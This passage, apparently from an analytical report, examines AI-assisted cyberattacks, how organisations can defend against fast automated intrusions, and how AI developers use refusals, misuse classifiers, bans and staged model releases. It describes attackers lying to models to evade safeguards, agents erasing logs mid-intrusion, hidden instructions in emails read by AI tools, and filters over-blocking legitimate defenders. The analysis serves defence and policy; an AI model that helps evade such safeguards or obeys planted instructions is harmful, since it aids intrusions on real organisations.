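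Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* adds that somebody shared the program in a group chat. The authorities believe others may have joined the attack, including a boy who was in his sixth year of primary school at the time. If he did, he may have been able to take part only because an older boy had already written the program. But the shared program would have helped him just as much if the older boy had written it without AI.

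In *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*, Antoniuk reports that a 15-year-old allegedly cancelled more than 46,000 Bandai Channel subscriptions. Police said he had taught himself programming and found a flaw himself, then used ChatGPT to develop a program that automated the attack. Without AI, he might have cancelled far fewer subscriptions, but he would still have found the flaw.

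The Japan Times (2025) reports that three boys aged 14 to 16 allegedly used other people's login details to sign up for Rakuten Mobile phone lines. The oldest reportedly led the development of a program that used ChatGPT and signed up for the lines automatically. The report doesn't describe an agent that chose its own next steps, so the case is weak evidence about what agents can do for beginners.

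### Would they have managed without AI?

The people who get caught may not be typical of attackers who use AI. Suppose 900 experienced criminals and 100 beginners use AI, and police catch 1% of the experienced criminals and 10% of the beginners. They would arrest nine experienced criminals and ten beginners, so beginners would make up more than half of the arrests but only a tenth of the attackers. People who want an audience are also easier to catch. The 17-year-old in the Kaikatsu case announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. But beginners whose attacks fail may never be noticed.

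Criminal forums include many people who never get caught or never achieve much. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that Hughes and colleagues studied these forums and found that AI coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, because using them well still required a lot of knowledge. This is some of the best evidence against a wave of new attackers. But a beginner whose agent does everything may have less need to ask a forum for help, so studies of forum posts could miss such people.

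Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score among the accounts that Anthropic banned. Skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. More users with low or medium skill also moved from preparing attacks to live operations during the year, which fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more. But Claude judged users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who gave an agent short, plain instructions could look like a beginner. The risk score also doesn't measure what each person could have done without AI.

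### Skill, labour, time and money

AI has reduced the skill needed to write attack programs, and probably the skill needed to exploit known flaws in undefended systems. There is much less evidence that a complete beginner can use it to run a profitable attack on a well-defended organisation. But none of these experiments gave complete beginners an agent as capable as the best ones of late 2026, so the skill requirement may already be lower than the results suggest.

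The evidence that agents save labour is stronger, and experienced attackers are probably best placed to use the time saved. Agents also create some work, because somebody has to check their results. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, experts rejected 25.5% of the findings reported by people with AI, compared with about 19% for people without it. A beginner could waste hours on a false result that an experienced attacker may recognise quickly.

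Beginners may save more time on a single task. In RAND's trial, novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, although neither result was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed to finish, so they could understate the benefit to novices. A slow novice who finishes only because of AI lowers the average speed of the AI group. Experienced attackers could still save more time in total by running agents against many targets at once.

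The price of AI is unlikely to keep out either group. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, AI use cost about 5% of each participant's $150 payment, or roughly $7.50 for eight hours of testing. AI saves the most money for people who would otherwise have had to hire an expert. But both groups still have other expenses. The boys in the Rakuten case allegedly bought more than three billion IDs and passwords and made about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency by reselling the phone lines, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025). ChatGPT could help with their program, but they still had to find someone to sell them the passwords and someone to buy the lines.

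## How can organisations defend against faster attacks?

An organisation can slow an attack down or respond to it sooner. In the autumn of 2026, government agencies and Google Threat Intelligence Group published advice in response to attacks that leave defenders very little time, but most of the measures the agencies recommend are older than AI agents. CISA recommends using them in layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next.

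### Fewer ways in

Attackers cannot break into a system over the internet if they cannot reach it. CISA therefore advises organisations to limit how many systems they expose to the internet and to add other protections to those that must stay exposed.

To defend against faster attacks, an organisation has to know which systems it owns, which can be difficult. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to preparing for fast attacks, warns that attackers look for neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old applications and services that one department set up by itself. The FBI suggests scanning the organisation's own internet addresses from outside and comparing the results with its inventory and with the list of systems its security provider has agreed to monitor. The scan may find a portal that nobody remembered or one that the provider was never asked to monitor.

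A large organisation cannot install every patch at once. CISA refers readers to its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 for help with prioritising security updates by risk. Such directives are compulsory for US federal civilian agencies, and other organisations can follow them voluntarily. Risk depends on where a flaw is as well as how severe it is. A moderate flaw that criminals are already exploiting in a public website may be more urgent than a severe one in a computer with no network connection. CISA suggests that owners consider taking a system offline if they cannot patch it soon.

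In its December warning, the FBI adds that AI-run attacks quickly combine several minor faults to gain control of a network. Suppose a forgotten test account can open a shared folder, and the folder contains an administrator's password. Each fault might seem minor on its own, but together they give an intruder an administrator's powers. Fixing either one closes that route. The FBI therefore recommends starting with faults along routes to critical systems, rather than working down a list sorted by severity.

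Attackers can start scanning for a flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement, according to research that the FBI cites. Few organisations can test and install an update that fast, so as well as patching quickly, they need to expose fewer systems to the internet.

Attackers who steal a password do not need a software flaw. Many organisations require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, but a fake login page can collect that code too. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and physical security keys, tie each login to the real site's address, so a fake site gets nothing that works on the real one. CISA also wants organisations to remove old login methods, which may still accept a password alone.

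Programs also log in to other programs, but they cannot press a button on a security key. The FBI recommends replacing their permanent credentials with short-lived ones that allow only a specific task. A stolen credential that expires after an hour is worthless to a thief who tries to sell it the next day.

### Limits on what an intruder can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, every account has only the permissions it needs. If a hotel's booking website can read room availability but not payroll records, someone who breaks into the website does not automatically get those records. Network segmentation adds boundaries between parts of a network, so the intruder would need another weakness or a stolen login to move from the website to the payroll system.

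The same principle applies to an organisation's own AI tools. The FBI says that a tool that reads invoices or customers' emails should not be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval, because either can contain hidden instructions.

These barriers may be most useful for giving defenders time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy practice network took 15.4 hours, so a security team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour would have had more than 14 hours to stop it.

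Logs record who signed in and what they changed, which helps defenders notice an intrusion and find every account the intruder used. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warns that AI agents can erase this evidence during the same automated operation as the break-in. CISA therefore advises sending logs to a separate system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. The FBI recommends keeping sign-in and administrative logs for at least 90 days.

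### Why automated attacks are noisy

An agent can try far more possibilities than a person has time for, but most attempts fail and leave traces. According to Martin, NCSC considers the current frameworks easy to detect for this reason. CISA recommends alerts for sudden bursts of activity and for disabled security tools. It also advises looking for outgoing connections that a system does not normally make.

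A burst of failed requests is easier to notice on a system that normally receives few. If a public website receives 100,000 failed requests on an ordinary day, 500 more will hardly show, but they would be obvious on a payroll server that normally receives ten. Segmentation can help here too, because intruders are easier to spot at a boundary that little legitimate traffic crosses.

Like Google, NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. An agent that makes fewer attempts, or waits longer between them, attacks more slowly, so defenders might get a weaker signal but more time to act on it. For now, attacks are usually easier to detect but leave less time to respond. In its November alert, the FBI said that ARTEX's noisy traffic might set off alarms but that the attack could be over before defenders had coordinated a response.

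### A 40-minute intrusion

Suppose an intruder needs 40 minutes to get from the first break-in to the data. The defenders' software raises an alert after 5 minutes. An analyst then takes 30 minutes to decide that the alert is real (triage) and another 60 to get approval to disconnect the system. These numbers are invented, but the FBI cites a security company's finding that the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 reached data theft within 72 minutes.

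The defenders disconnect the system after 95 minutes, 55 minutes after the intruder has finished. Faster detection would hardly help, because even with an instant alert the defenders would still take 90 minutes to disconnect the system. Zorz reports that Roth made the same point: "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour."

| Who decides to disconnect? | Time of disconnection | Result |
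|---|---|---|
| A manager, after triage | 95 minutes | 55 minutes too late |
| The analyst, with approval given in advance | 35 minutes | 5 minutes to spare |
| Software, as soon as it raises the alert | 5 minutes | 35 minutes to spare |

Approving the action in advance saves an hour and requires no new technology. The FBI recommends listing in writing what the person on call may do and naming a substitute for any manager who cannot be reached. CISA advises choosing people who can take approved and tested containment steps during an incident.

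Five minutes is a small margin, though. If triage is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 minutes, it still averages 30, but the analyst finishes before the intruder only when it takes less than 35:

(35 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 62.5%

More than a third of intrusions would still succeed. Automatic disconnection would stop every intrusion in this example, as long as the software always raises the alert after 5 minutes.

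Containment also has to remove the intruder completely. The FBI notes that blocking new sign-ins to an account may leave an existing session open, which would let an intruder who is already signed in keep their access. It advises organisations to test this with a practice account and to check for stolen machine credentials.

### What a false alarm costs

Automatic containment sometimes disconnects a system that nobody has attacked. Suppose an online shop loses $2,000 in sales for every hour it is offline, and an analyst takes 30 minutes to recognise a false alarm and reconnect it. Each false alarm then costs $1,000. If stopping a real intrusion saves $200,000, and a slower response would save nothing, automatic disconnection pays when

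*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*) = 1,000 / 201,000 ≈ 0.5%

where *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *C* is the cost of a false alarm and *L* is the loss that disconnection prevents. The shop comes out ahead if more than about one alarm in 200 is real.

If the alarm goes off at night and nobody is on duty to reconnect the shop, ten hours offline would cost $20,000, and at least one alarm in 11 would have to be real to justify disconnecting it. Suspending a single employee's account by mistake might cost only $25 in lost work. If suspending the account would prevent the same loss as disconnecting the shop, one real alarm in about 8,000 is enough to justify it.

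This is why the FBI tells organisations to start with narrow, easily reversible actions. Each action needs a set time for review and someone who can undo it. In *Countershift 01*, the FBI says that any action that could interrupt an essential service should be left to the person with authority over that service. That person should write down in advance when they would take the service offline. The December warning is less cautious and tells organisations to isolate affected systems automatically. A hospital could follow both by letting software isolate an office laptop but requiring a person's approval before it disconnects the computers in intensive care. The formula is little help with those computers, because a mistake could kill a patient.

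An organisation can find many of its mistakes by rehearsing. The FBI suggests choosing one service and one everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill. Staff trigger a protection and check that it notifies the right person, that this person can reverse it, and that customers can still pay. A rehearsal might reveal that the only person who can reconnect the payment system is on holiday. CISA also recommends practising how to preserve evidence, since staff rushing to restore a system could wipe the records that show how the intruder got in.

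### Defensive minimalism

Roth doubts that detection can close the gap and proposes "defensive minimalism" instead. As Zorz describes it, an organisation would let attackers reach only the few capabilities that people need for their work. It may therefore have to give up working systems that some people like, as well as forgotten ones.

The benefit is easy to illustrate. Suppose a town council has 30 services on the internet, and each has a 2% chance per year of giving an attacker a way in. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

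1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The risk falls to 18% with ten services and to just under 10% with five. The first 20 closures lower it by 27 percentage points, and the next five by less than nine. Those five closures will probably also be a greater loss, because a sensible council closes the least useful services first.

How often a service is used is an unreliable guide to whether a council can give it up. The council can easily give up an online form that twelve residents use each year to report broken benches, since they can phone instead. But engineers might use remote access to a flood pump only twice a year, on the two nights when the roads are under water and they can't drive to it. The council would do better to keep that connection and restrict who can use it.

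Removing a feature can also create new risks. If staff lose a convenient way to share files with a supplier, some may start using their personal accounts, which the council does not monitor. Removing features works only if people can still do their jobs, and the security team may not know enough about those jobs to decide alone what to remove.

The Canadian government found unauthorised activity on its networks, apparently by hackers with AI-enabled tools. The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reports that the government might take some public web pages down while it installed patches. This would temporarily block both residents and attackers from those pages. A permanent closure needs a stronger justification, because residents would still lack access after the patches were installed.

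### Small organisations and old equipment

Small organisations have trouble following the standard advice because much of it requires somebody to be available at all times. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. If each costs $80,000 a year, a small water utility would spend $400,000 a year to keep one person on watch for alerts. AI could take over some of the work, but the NCSC's David Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on yet.

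Twenty utilities sharing the service would pay $20,000 each. Louis Eichenbaum, one of the specialists who called for shared monitoring, told Zurier that the US government should help fund it and supply detection rules that work with the tools small organisations already own.

A shared security service works less well if agents attack several members at once. If five utilities raise an alert at the same moment and one analyst spends 30 minutes on each, the fifth gets an answer after two and a half hours. The service therefore needs extra staff it can call in, or permission to contain some attacks automatically.

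Old equipment causes different problems. Its manufacturer may no longer release patches, and it may not support modern login methods. Installing an update can also mean stopping a machine that is supposed to run all year. The owner can often put a newer device in front of the old one to check logins and block unnecessary connections, but this costs money and somebody has to maintain the new device. "Tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

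The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in September that threat actors were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet. The campaign affected water, energy and food facilities, among others. Disconnecting these systems can itself be dangerous, and the FBI notes that running them in a restricted mode is sometimes safer than shutting them down completely. For example, a treatment plant might block all remote access and let staff run the pumps from the control room.

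### Countershift and incident reporting

The FBI started a national campaign called Countershift on 30 November 2026. *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day programme on six topics, including fast attacks, stolen software credentials, tampered updates and outages that disable the systems needed for recovery. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that all 55 FBI field offices are taking part and that businesses of any size can get help.

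The advice suits small organisations well because it starts with one service and two protections they already have. It also includes questions to ask an outside IT provider, such as which attacks the provider will block without asking first. A business owner with no security training could ask these questions but might struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Countershift does less to address the cost of defence. *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes John Strand, who called the recommendations "solid" but said that many municipalities could not afford to carry them out. He added that earlier campaigns had mostly reached people who already agreed with them. CISA offers free scanning of internet addresses, but only to US government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations, so a small business outside those groups would have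 to pay for scanning or do it itself.

The campaign also encourages victims to report attacks sooner. Sanders writes that many contact the FBI only after an attack is over. An early report can help organisations that the attacker has not reached yet. The attacker who targeted 1,200 websites was active for about three weeks. If the attempts were spread evenly, a warning at the end of the third day would have come before about 1,030 of them. But a warning the next day would have come too late to stop the attacker who stole thousands of login details in under six hours.

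Victims may hesitate to report an attack because other organisations get most of the benefit. Reporting takes up staff time during an emergency, and victims may worry about publicity or lawsuits. The aims of the FBI's cyber strategy include easier reporting and faster help after an incident. If victims get useful help in return, they benefit from reporting too.

Governments can sometimes warn an organisation before anyone breaks in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has been aware for several months of servers running ARTEX that target Canadian organisations, and it notifies the organisations it knows are targets. Such warnings help only if someone reads them, so the FBI asks organisations to decide who receives government alerts and how quickly those alerts should reach someone who can check the systems.

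### How well do these measures work?

CISA's alert gives no figures for how much each measure reduces the number or severity of intrusions. Its advice draws on real incidents, which is a good reason to follow it, but it does not show which measure a small firm should pay for first. NCSC believes good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. That is an expert judgement about past cases, and it is easier to identify a missing protection after an attack than to have every protection in place beforehand.

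Some cases provide more direct evidence. In one attack described in the FBI's November alert, security software on the victim's machines blocked an attempt to spread to the servers that control a Windows network. According to the same alert, attackers had looked for computers without such software, so an organisation that protects most of its machines may still be vulnerable through the rest. The attacker whom Amazon investigated in early 2026 gave up on patched systems and moved to easier ones. Patching clearly helped those organisations, but it may have partly shifted the attacks to others. The attacker would have fewer easy targets if everybody patched.

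Money and expertise do not guarantee safety either. Otto reports that recent breaches at the CIA and the US Treasury have been linked to ARTEX. It is unclear which of the recommended measures were in place on the breached systems, so these cases do not show that the measures fail.

Comparing organisations that use a measure with those that do not can be misleading. A firm that patches quickly probably also has more staff and better backups, so some of the apparent benefit of patching would come from those. A randomised trial would avoid this problem but would have to be large. If 2% of small firms suffer a serious intrusion each year and a measure halves that, researchers would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. In a 90-day trial with the same annual rates, they would need about 9,400 in each group.

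## What can AI developers do to hinder attackers and help defenders?

An organisation can usually respond to an attack only once the attack reaches its systems. A company that runs a commercial AI model may be able to act sooner, because an attacker's agent sends every request to the model through the company's servers. The company can refuse the request, close the account or warn the target. It can also let defenders use a powerful new model before everyone else.

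### Refusals, filters and bans

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with crime. But a model mostly has to rely on what users tell it about themselves, and users can lie, as GTG-1002 did. Developers therefore add classifiers, which check for signs of misuse. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists classifiers, protections inside the model and the closing of malicious accounts as safeguards for Gemini. Attackers have evaded such safeguards, and Anthropic says sophisticated groups continuously test its safeguards.

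A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack, because many steps of an intrusion look harmless alone. The company learns more by looking at all of an account's activity. Suppose a filter flags 10% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary customer's (invented numbers again). Closing every account at the first flag would, within 50 requests, catch more than 99% of attackers but also shut out nearly 40% of ordinary customers. Waiting for three flags would catch 89% of attackers and shut out only 1.4% of ordinary customers over the same number of requests.

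The example assumes that flags are independent and that each attacker has one account. Some attackers have several accounts, so investigators also look for similarities between accounts. Anthropic connected several clusters of activity to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates seemed to have their own tools, but their methods and aims matched.

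Developers can also study banned accounts to help them recognise future attackers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) introduces Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts. Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect users like the most dangerous ones in the study, who differed from the others in how they linked the stages of an attack.

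Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that in each cyber case it stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, although someone used one of them for illicit distillation.

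That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the stronger models' safeguards work. Fable had been on general release for less than three months when the period ended, and only selected organisations had direct access to Mythos. The report also describes only misuse that Anthropic noticed and selected as notable or new, so it cannot show what share of attackers the company catches.

Bans can also come late. One attacker used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months, and another used a stolen key for about three weeks. A ban would have done little against the attacker who collected thousands of login details in under six hours. A banned attacker can buy another account or switch to a different company's model. Bans may be one reason underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, though rising demand would also raise them.

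Warning a victim can help them more than banning the attacker from the model. A banned attacker still has any passwords they stole, but a victim who knows about the theft can change them.

### The same request from a tester or a thief

A penetration tester and a thief can send a model the same request, for example to check whether a program has a known flaw and explain how to exploit it. The model cannot determine which of them has the owner's permission.

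A filter that blocks attackers also blocks some defenders, and if attackers are rare, it can block more defenders than attackers. Suppose a company receives a million security-related requests, 1% of them from attackers, and its filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 9,500 malicious requests and 19,800 legitimate ones, so about two thirds of the blocked requests are legitimate. A stricter filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 10% of the legitimate ones would stop 400 more malicious requests, but also 79,200 more legitimate ones.

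Measured error rates would show whether real filters do better than this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains how the company balances access against misuse but gives no error rates. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, but their tasks were simulated attacks, which a model might reasonably refuse.

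Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the classifiers missed too many attackers, blocked too many defenders or both.

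Developers can block fewer defenders by checking who their users are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes some safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for security teams it has approved. Verification has the same drawbacks as vetted access to attack tools, but without it, a hospital's security team would face the same filter as an anonymous customer with a new account.

### Who gets the strongest models first?

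Anthropic has released its strongest models in stages. On 7 April 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an expansion to around 150 more.

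Anthropic wrote in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of that class, to everyone, but blocked "dual-use" security work, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Penetration testers therefore couldn't use the stronger model for much of their work, but they could apply for fewer restrictions on a weaker one.

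In August, Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Business customers can have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person has to approve. Security companies can build similar products. Customers cannot give the model other instructions, so they cannot ask it to write an exploit. A list of flaws would still interest an attacker, so the provider has to make sure that customers scan only code they are entitled to scan.

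OpenAI has restricted access to some of its models too. On 30 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to selected defenders first, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). Doolpa calls this a direct response to a product that Anthropic had released a few hours earlier. The timing of the announcement may have been a response, but OpenAI almost certainly began preparing the model before Anthropic's release.

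Anthropic then paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until its classifiers improve. Amodei disclosed the pause on 30 November, and Eadicicco (2026) also reported it in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause has no fixed end. The six-week delay in Johnson's headline refers to a separate decision to postpone training the next model until at least January.

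A pause by one company does not stop its competitors. In early September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers, and proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits. The pause costs Anthropic sales, which makes it more convincing than a promise. It also helps the company's reputation for caution, which Amodei says has attracted many of its employees.

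### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software in about a month and a half, by Anthropic's count. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

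Outsiders cannot check most of this, because partners keep the details private while they repair their products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

More information is available about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic publishes running totals, and these are the figures for 2 November 2026:

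| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The Cloud Security Alliance had earlier put the number at 97 out of 1,596, or about one in sixteen. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

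In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This average can include only flaws that already have patches, and the easiest repairs tend to come first, which may explain why it seems inconsistent with the table. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a much harsher view of the same records. It counts only 217 fixes, and says that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November while recording just 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. The count of 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic.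 It is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed, though many users may not have installed the patches yet.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine. The percentage is correct for the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, but Cornelißen points out that these are only 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix.

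Unreviewed reports seem to be much less reliable. More than 3,200 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. VulnCheck says curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl may not be typical, but its developers still had to read all 34 reports.

Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. It could equally reflect success, because finding a flaw first and patching it quietly is supposed to prevent exploitation. To tell which reading is right, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

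VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates on Anthropic's list, and believes that other people often found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. If defenders keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools may find some of them too. That would make it more valuable to find flaws early and more dangerous to fix them slowly.

### Who does the repairs?

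A company that scans its own code can start repairs at once. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its code scanner to business customers, they used an ordinary Opus model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source total in the table. Anthropic says this is because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. The flaws may also have differed in difficulty.

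AI developers can help volunteer maintainers by sending them fewer, better bug reports. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This averages fewer than 17 reports per project, which a small team might manage to read. Checking the findings still takes time, but GitHub and Microsoft can pay for it more easily than a volunteer can.

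Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for projects that ask for them. The company began offering the scans because it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000. Projects that accept unreviewed results get them sooner but must check them themselves.

Other companies supply fixes as well as reports. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, has dealt with 400 open-source vulnerabilities through a project called Lightwell, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). Google's AI agent Big Sleep looks for flaws, and another of its agents, CodeMender, repairs them automatically.

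In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. These credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for the time a maintainer spends deciding whether the patch is safe. Anthropic had also given $4 million in direct donations, which may do more for projects that are short of people rather than computing.

### The patch wave

The repairs also create work for everyone who uses the software. In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of NCSC warned of a "patch wave". NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes the wave to technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. AI is now uncovering decades of this debt. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Whitehouse expected a "forced correction", and The Record's *British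 cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* adds that many of the updates would be urgent.

The increase in patches had begun by late May, when one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months.

Even a modest increase in patches can be serious for the people who install them. Suppose a hospital's IT team can test and install 40 patches a week, and 40 arrive. If the number rises to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 500 within six months. A system like exploit_agent could turn each patch in the backlog into an exploit. A head start that makes the software safer can therefore put users who are slow to install patches at greater risk for a while.

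The NCSC has also warned organisations that want to run AI scanners themselves that finding flaws could make security worse if a team has no process for managing and fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. A small firm with 200 uninstalled updates would gain more from installing them than from discovering another flaw.

The pressure may ease eventually. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, compares AI tools with Metasploit and other programs that made hacking easier in the 2000s. Attackers used those programs, but serious defenders also made them part of ordinary testing. The commentary predicts that AI will expose some organisations before they can respond and then become part of defenders' routine. The comparison is reasonable for organisations that test their systems, but less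 reassuring for those that never adopted the earlier tools.

### Why defenders cannot use agents as freely

Defenders would find it easier to make repairs quickly if they could leave more of the work to agents. According to Martin's account, the NCSC's David Chismon thinks that attackers have a lasting advantage because their agents get clearer feedback. An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked and keep trying until it does, but a defender's agent that changes a firewall rule may never learn whether the change stopped anybody.

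A defensive agent also changes systems that people are using, so someone has to assess each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a defensive mistake that shut down the company's IT, except that the mistake would give them someone to blame.

NCSC still sees a role for agents in defence. Chismon suggests judging each task by how far its effects reach, how much damage a mistake could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and how easily someone can reverse it. Summarising reports about new threats for a human analyst is a good place to start, because a poor summary does not take any system offline. NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, which will use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

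Chismon's argument applies less to software makers. They can test a patch on a copy of the program, which gives an agent fairly clear feedback on whether the flaw is gone and the program still passes its other tests. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with NCSC, includes making systems harder to attack among the main defensive uses of AI. Agents may therefore help defenders most before software reaches its users, when changes need much less care than they do once it is running in a hospital.

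### Open-weight models

Refusals and account checks do much less to stop attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines. The model's developer cannot see their requests, close their accounts or recall the copies, and users can alter the model. Any head start that defenders get from a restricted model therefore lasts, at most, until an open-weight model can do the same things.

In July, AISI put that gap at four to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the head start would have ended between early August and early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The estimate may not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview, so defenders may have had longer. The public totals leave out many flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed in their own products, but for much open-source software,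 a few months was not long enough to patch the flaws.

The best argument for restricting the most capable open-weight models is that it would extend defenders' head start. If defenders close half of the remaining flaws every four months, 35% would still be open after six months and 21% after nine. Three extra months would remove two-fifths of the flaws that attackers could otherwise have used. In May, Anthropic warned that if anyone released a model as capable as Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, exploiting flawed software would soon become dramatically cheaper and easier for almost anyone. A company can't take back published weights, so it can't correct a mistake by tightening the filters, as it could with a commercial model.

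Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if governments restricted free competitors. The warning may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want evidence from organisations with less to gain, such as AISI.

Defenders would also lose out without open-weight models. A government department may not want to send secret code to a foreign company's servers, and a charity may not be able to pay for a commercial model. Both can run an open-weight model on their own computers, and outside researchers can study it in ways they can't study a closed model. Vetted access replaces only part of this, because the company still decides who qualifies and can reverse its decision.

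Restrictions would also do little about attacks that are already possible. NCSC found attackers running their frameworks on cheap open-weight models and exploiting old weaknesses. They could keep doing this with the copies they already have. Attackers can also use closed models. GTG-1002 used Claude, and the attacker behind the website campaign appears to have used it too. A restriction in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei, who wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, accepts that governments would have to work together to slow AI down.

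A general ban on open-weight models would therefore take useful tools away from defenders while leaving attackers with the models they already use. The case for a temporary delay is stronger, at least for the few models that independent tests show to be unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. A three-month delay would harm defenders much less than a ban, but it would help only if developers in several countries observed it and maintainers had enough people to use the time.
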